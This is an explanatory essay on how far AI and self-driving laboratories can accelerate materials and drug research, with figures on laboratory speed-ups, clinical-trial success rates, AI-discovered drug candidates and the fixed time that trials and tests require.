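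Universities are also building new laboratories. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology announced one called E-MAP in September 2026. According to *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development*, it is meant to investigate thousands of material variants for thin-film solar cells and other devices that use light. Attwood (2026) reports in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* that a system with two robotic arms has prepared candidate materials for heat shields in aircraft engines. The system's main advance is that it measures out liquids and heats samples in a furnace in one automated sequence. The Nottingham group has published its work, but Attwood's article gives no figure for the speed-up.

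*The Mobile Robotic Process Chemist*, by Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026), comes closer to comparing a robot with people. A mobile robot moves between a chemical reactor and an instrument that analyses the product, and cleans the reactor between runs. The robot's yields and purity matched those of human chemists. Brass and colleagues project that with several reactors it could do up to 12 times as many reactions a week as a person. A week has about four times as many hours as a person works, so running reactors in parallel would have to account for the remaining factor of about three.

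The table lists these claims alongside two that Brown and colleagues make about other laboratories and one from the Scientific American article *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026).

| Laboratory | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, making and testing electrodes | 3 times as fast | The same work by hand |
| Mobile process chemist | Up to 12 times the weekly output | One chemist (a projection) |
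| ARES, growing carbon nanotubes | Up to 100 times the throughput | Conventional experiments |
| A-Lab in 2026 | About 100 times as fast per round | A human researcher (reported by a journalist) |
| Lila Sciences | 30 times as fast | Experts' estimate |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | 40% lower cost | Another group's published result |

Ada's speed-up is the smallest and has one of the clearest baselines. The comparison covers making, examining and testing an electrode, whereas a count of samples might cover only the fastest step.

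*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely cited paper from 2024, can't supply the evidence that is missing here. It reported that an AI tool had led scientists at a large company to discover 44% more materials and had increased the number of new products. In 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a doctoral student, disavowed the paper and said it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

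### The people who keep the machines running

The A-Lab runs at night with nobody in the room. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, according to Sisson, the work stops and the system alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. In the early days, the team had to rig up a fake finger so the robots could start one of the machines.

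Ginkgo's staff did the routine but constant work of preparing chemicals and plastic plates, loading them into the system and taking them out again. Calibration took more skill. In the first round, results from identical mixtures on the same plate varied by more than 40%, too much for GPT-5 to learn reliably from small differences. The staff tested the liquids by hand, diluted some and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

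Unusual samples also need people. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the A-Lab's 17 failures. The usual remedy is to grind the sample again and heat it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the A-Lab's software had no option to do this. When researchers did it by hand, they made two of the missing compounds. R&D World reports a similar limitation in AutoLabs, which turns a conversation with a scientist into instructions for laboratory machines. The complete physical robot could carry out only two of five test experiments.

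Checking the results may be the hardest job to automate. The A-Lab's software was wrong or overconfident about four of its 40 reported successes, and it took outside chemists to question whether the compounds were new. If machines produce 100 times as many results and experts have to check each one, checking becomes the bottleneck. AI can probably do much of the checking too, but its checks are worth less if it makes the same mistakes as the system that produced the results.

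### Costs and numbers

Brown and colleagues say that simplified self-driving laboratories made from off-the-shelf parts can cost less than $50,000. They describe these as test beds, so a laboratory that does demanding research will usually cost more. A group's first self-driving laboratory takes years of work, and people then have to update its software and replace its parts. The next project is easier if the group designed the equipment to be rearranged.

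Governments have made some large investments. Canada awarded $200 million to the Acceleration Consortium, a network of universities, companies and public bodies that aims to speed up materials discovery. The European Commission put €20 million into a battery project that uses similar methods. Private investors have added hundreds of millions of dollars, including $200 million for Lila Sciences. These sums pay for staff, training and software as well as machines, so they don't show what a single laboratory costs.

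There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of self-driving laboratories. Brown and colleagues list ten examples in materials science, and Xu and colleagues compare 26 physical systems across several sciences. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies, but some of these are about the same laboratory. The number must also depend on how much human help a laboratory can have and still count as self-driving.

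### Where the method works

Self-driving laboratories work best when a small sample is enough, a machine can measure the result quickly, and the aim is to improve a number such as yield or conductivity. Many problems with thin films, nanoparticles, catalysts and liquid mixtures meet these conditions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* that such laboratories were still limited to single aims and simple procedures. They tried to go further with a laboratory that has several instruments for making, copying and reading DNA and related molecules.

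Brown and colleagues warn that one slow step can remove most of the benefit. They recommend replacing slow measurements with quicker ones that predict their results, though few laboratories do this yet. The protein project shows the risk of relying on quicker measurements, since a mixture's performance in a robot's plate may be a poor predictor of its performance elsewhere.

The effect on materials science as a whole has been small so far. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) states that automated tools have not considerably changed the overall rate at which chemists discover and make materials, and that predicted materials now outnumber synthesised ones by orders of magnitude. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in materials discovery, reports that researchers have predicted millions of stable structures and made several hundred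 of them.

Evidence that self-driving laboratories have led to products in use is weaker still. Adesiji and colleagues credit them with discoveries in lasers, mechanical structures and battery materials, but a discovery can be years away from a product. None of the studies described here reports a new material reaching the market. Brown and colleagues mostly describe commercial products as a future prospect, and Lila Sciences plans to leave manufacturing to partners. This could change quickly, since most of these laboratories are only a few years old and many of their builders have spent that time getting the equipment to work.

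### What if there were thousands of them?

There are still too few self-driving laboratories to have had much effect on a whole field, however good they are. The A-Lab tried to make 57 materials in 17 days, a rate of about 1,200 a year. At that rate, trying to make a million predicted materials would take one laboratory roughly 800 years and a thousand laboratories about ten months.

Testing more samples would help most when there are many separate problems to work on, and less within a single search. If the quality of samples follows a bell curve and a laboratory tests them at random, the best of 100 will typically be 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Each tenfold increase in testing brings a slightly smaller improvement than the one before, until researchers find a better family of materials to search.

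Running more experiments also eventually reduces the benefit of using an algorithm to choose them. Adesiji and colleagues compared the best samples found by algorithms and by random testing. The algorithms' advantage was greatest after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because random testing eventually finds the good samples too. So a laboratory can't multiply a sixfold acceleration factor by a hundredfold increase in throughput and expect to make progress 600 times as fast.

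Even modest gains in experimental speed could greatly increase research effort when thinking is abundant. In the earlier illustration with an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the thinking raised research effort only 1.8-fold. If laboratories like Ada also tripled experimental work, effort would rise 4.6-fold. With a β of 3.1, technology would eventually be 64% above its old path instead of 21%.

Building that many laboratories would still take engineers, technicians and specialised machines. If each new one takes a research group several years to set up, the expansion will be slow. Standard equipment would help, as would AI that can set up laboratories, which Bai and colleagues are trying to develop. The tripling would also have to apply to all experimental work, including the durability tests and trials that come after screening, and faster robots can't shorten many of those much.

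## Trials, prototypes and other tests that take fixed time

Faster laboratory machines don't speed up a test that has to wait for something outside the laboratory. A plant breeder who grows a new variety in an open field usually gets one harvest a year. A company testing a treatment for a slowly progressing disease has to wait until treated and untreated patients differ. Drug development is the best-documented case.

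### How long a drug takes and how often it fails

Before the first human trial, researchers choose a target (usually a protein involved in the disease), find a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in cells and animals. These steps often take three to six years, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's clinical results. The trials take longer. IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, reports a median of ten years for clinical development in 2025 in *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026).

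The whole path therefore takes roughly 13 to 16 years. Figures from the 1990s in *Pharma. R&D*, a set of lecture slides, add up to about 15 years, so decades of better computers haven't visibly shortened the path.

Most drug candidates fail during development. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analysed 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023, each covering one drug for one disease.

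| Stage | Main question | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | 47.3% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 28.0% |
| Phase III | Does a large trial confirm it? | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | Is the evidence good enough? | 91.8% |
| All four | | 6.7% |

A similar analysis in 2014 put the overall chance at 10.4%. Chancellor thinks some decline may be inevitable because companies tried to treat the easier diseases first, which would be another case of ideas getting harder to find.

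### Instant discovery or fewer failures?

If AI made everything before the first human trial instant, including the animal tests, and trials stayed as they are, developing a drug would take ten years. Each new drug would arrive three to six years sooner, a cut of 23% to 38%. But if companies kept running the same number of trials, they would not get more drugs approved per year in the long run, because a shorter wait would not change how many candidates enter trials or how many of them succeed.

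Now suppose AI leaves all the durations alone but doubles the chance that a candidate succeeds.

| | Years from target to approval | Approvals per 1,000 candidates entering trials |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 13–16 | 67 |
| Instant discovery | 10 | 67 |
| Double the chance of success | 13–16 | 134 |
| Both | 10 | 134 |

Doubling a trial's chance of success doubles expected progress per year, even though the trial takes just as long. If β for drugs were 3.1, as in the whole economy, a permanent doubling of research productivity would eventually leave drug technology about 25% above its old path.

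If the improvement comes in Phase II, where most candidates fail, 265 of every 1,000 candidates would go on to Phase III instead of 132, and Phase III trials are the most expensive. A company that couldn't run more Phase III trials would get the same number of approvals from half as many early trials, which would save money but produce no extra drugs. Even if every candidate succeeded, approvals would rise only 15-fold unless more candidates entered trials.

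Duration still matters when one drug builds on the trial results of another. In 30 years, researchers get through about two generations of drugs if each cycle takes 14.5 years, and three if it takes ten.

### Success rates of AI-designed drugs

The best-known evidence on whether AI has raised the chance of success is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group. It found 75 AI-discovered compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II.

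The Phase I result looks very good, but the Phase II result is inconclusive. Some reviewers call the 40% Phase II success rate ordinary because older averages were also about 40%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data firm PitchBook compares it with a current average of 29% and finds it encouraging. With only ten drugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%, which is compatible with both no improvement and a doubling.

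The label "AI-discovered" is also loose. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that it covers everything from drugs whose first lead came from AI to drugs developed with AI throughout, and that many of the reported outcomes come from the companies themselves.

A newer comparison uses only programmes with verified AI involvement. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies' programmes without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few have reached Phase III to compare. Roland warns that the group of AI-enabled programmes is fairly small. Success rates across the industry haven't changed, and development has become slower.

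*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a plausible explanation for why AI would help in Phase I but not in Phase II. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, for example whether the body absorbs and tolerates it. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules but not yet much better at picking targets. A less flattering explanation, which *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and colleagues, is that most AI programmes have chosen well-known targets that were already unlikely to cause safety problems.

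A high Phase I pass rate isn't always a good sign, either. In Chancellor's data, more than 75% of drugs across the industry passed Phase I in 2006–08. The rate fell below 40% after companies started looking for early signs of benefit in Phase I and dropping drugs that showed none. Small AI companies might just be dropping fewer drugs. Roland reasonably replies that weak drugs would then fail in Phase II and lower the pass rate there, which hasn't happened.

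If the 75% is real and the later stages stay at the industry average, 10.6% of AI-designed candidates would reach the market instead of 6.7%, or 1.6 times as many. The Boston Consulting Group also judged the net effect positive but modest, according to ProMarket.

### The most advanced candidates

Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI picked its target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* gives a time of about 18 months for this work, compared with a typical four to five years. Insilico says in *AI Meets IPF* that its projects now take an average of 13 months to produce a drug candidate, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years.

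Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) published the first results in patients in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the trial gave 71 adults in China either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, on top of their usual treatment. It mainly tested safety, and the rare side effects included liver problems and diarrhoea. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 mg a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those who took the placebo.

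The difference is promising, but each group had only about 18 people, and a convincing test needs many more. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Phase III trial of admilparant, another drug for the same disease, which enrolled about 1,255 adults and measured their lung function after 52 weeks. The 60 mg dose worked. The 120 mg dose slowed the decline but missed statistical significance, which few people would have predicted without running the trial.

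Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase III trial. Phase I began in 2021, so human testing had taken about five years by then, more than three times as long as the discovery work.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by Takeda, is further along. Its Phase III trials covered nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). Gardner's *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026) reports that it beat a rival pill in a direct comparison. A decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable, because its discoverers relied heavily on physics-based simulation.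 As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

Other drugs have failed in trials. Recursion's REC-994 showed little benefit in patients. IntuitionLabs' *AI discovered drugs clinical trials 2026* notes that Schrödinger, which sells drug-design software, stopped developing its own drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after it killed two people.

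### When failure is cheap

A low success rate matters much less when the test is quick. For example, suppose an AI designs proteins to bind to a chosen target, and each design has a 10% chance of doing so.

If the designs succeed or fail independently, testing 29 gives a 95% chance that at least one binds. A single 96-well plate can hold them all, so the failures waste little time or money. A drug entering Phase I has a 6.7% chance of approval, which is of the same order as a design's chance of binding, but a large company would need years to find 29 drugs to put through human trials. Binding to its target is also only the first of many tests a protein must pass to become a medicine.

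Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides innovation into choosing a question, finding an idea, producing a design and testing it. In drug development, AI has transformed the design stage because it can screen billions of molecules, and the bottleneck has moved to trials. In chip design, AI can lay out circuits in hours instead of months, but engineers still have to choose the architecture, and a factory still has to make the chip and check its reliability. In software, the tests are digital too, so AI can go through all four stages thousands of times without any physical work.

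Oettl's formula implies larger gains from AI than his examples suggest. It multiplies the productivities of the four stages, so making design ten times as productive makes research ten times as productive, however slow the tests are. If the elasticity of substitution between the stages were 0.5 and all four were equally important, the same improvement would speed up research by only 29%. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote Demis Hassabis's hope of cutting the ten years it takes to design a drug to months or weeks. That may well be possible for the design work, but trials alone take about ten years.

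### Can a quicker measurement replace the wait?

A surrogate measure, which is a quick result that predicts a slower one, can shorten the time a test physically requires. Lung trials already use surrogates when they measure breathing rather than survival.

Battery testing shows how much time a good surrogate can save. Engineers find out how many charges a cell survives by charging and discharging it until it wears out. At two hours a cycle, 2,000 cycles take more than five months. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict a cell's lifetime from its first 100 cycles and used Bayesian optimisation to choose which charging methods to try. They searched 224 methods in 16 days, whereas testing every method to the end would have taken more than 500 days.

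The model could do this only because the group had already run similar cells until they failed. A new battery chemistry might wear out in a different way, and then somebody would have to run new cells to failure. Batteries also age while they sit unused. Engineers speed this up with heat, and if ageing doubles in speed with every 10 °C, a test at 45 °C can reproduce ten years of ageing at 25 °C in two and a half years. But heat can set off reactions that would never happen in normal use.

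The record is worse in medicine. Surrogates in Phase I were meant to weed out bad drugs early, so pass rates in Phases II and III should have risen, but they fell in Chancellor's data. A surrogate can also be dangerously wrong. In the late 1980s, a large trial found that two drugs made heart patients more likely to die, even though they suppressed irregular heartbeats.

Simulation would remove the physical wait if it could predict what a drug does in a patient. Current models mostly predict from past records. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a model that, given one drug that won approval and one that didn't, picks the approved one about 80% of the time. But its main inputs include the results of earlier trials, so it can't replace those trials.

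Such a model could still raise the success rate. Suppose a company used one this accurate before Phase II to drop the lower-scoring half of its candidates. If the scores follow bell curves, the pass rate would rise from 28% to about 45%, though the company would lose about a fifth of the drugs that would have worked. No trial would finish sooner, but the same number of trials would yield 1.6 times as many successes.

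### How much of the ten years is biology?

For many diseases, observing how a treatment affects patients takes up a surprisingly small part of the ten years. A 12-week Phase II trial and a 52-week Phase III trial, like the two lung trials above, follow patients for a combined 64 weeks. Much of the remaining time goes on planning, recruiting patients, analysing results, raising money and waiting for permission. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials had grown by three months. That extra time was not needed to observe the treatments' effects.

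Larger networks of hospitals could speed up recruitment. A trial that needs 1,200 patients, enrols 50 a month and treats each for a year takes three years. With twice as many hospitals it would take two years, and with unlimited hospitals it would still take one. For a rare disease there may not be enough patients to recruit faster, and if many companies expanded their trials at once, they would compete for the same patients.

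Companies can also save time by combining phases. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*, a study of how investors could fund such trials, assumes that a joint Phase II and III trial takes 37 months, while running the two in sequence typically takes 6.7 years. This saves about three and a half years without better AI, roughly as much as instant discovery would. The 37-month figure comes from a trial programme for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, with about 160 patients per drug and six months of follow-up, so it is too optimistic for diseases that need larger or longer trials.

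Choosing patients better can reduce the number a trial needs. If a drug helps only half of the people with a disease, and doctors can tell which half, a trial of just those people sees twice the average effect and needs about a quarter as many patients. Doctors would have to screen twice that number to find them, so recruitment would take about half as long as in a trial of everyone with the disease. Each patient's treatment would take the same time. A 2021 report by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, found that programmes which selected patients with a biological marker had about a 16% chance of approval, against 8% for the rest. Some of this gap must exist because researchers have good markers mainly for diseases they already understand.

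There is strong evidence that changing the rules can remove purely institutional delays. BIO puts the average time from Phase I to approval at 10.5 years and calls the Covid-19 vaccines an exception. Regulators first authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies overlapped trial phases, governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked, and regulators read the data as it arrived. Faster review alone saves much less time. The FDA's priority review of zasocitinib, for example, has a target of six months instead of ten.

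The vaccine trials were also quick because so many people were catching Covid-19 that the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers showed up within months. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia would need years to show a difference, whatever the regulations.
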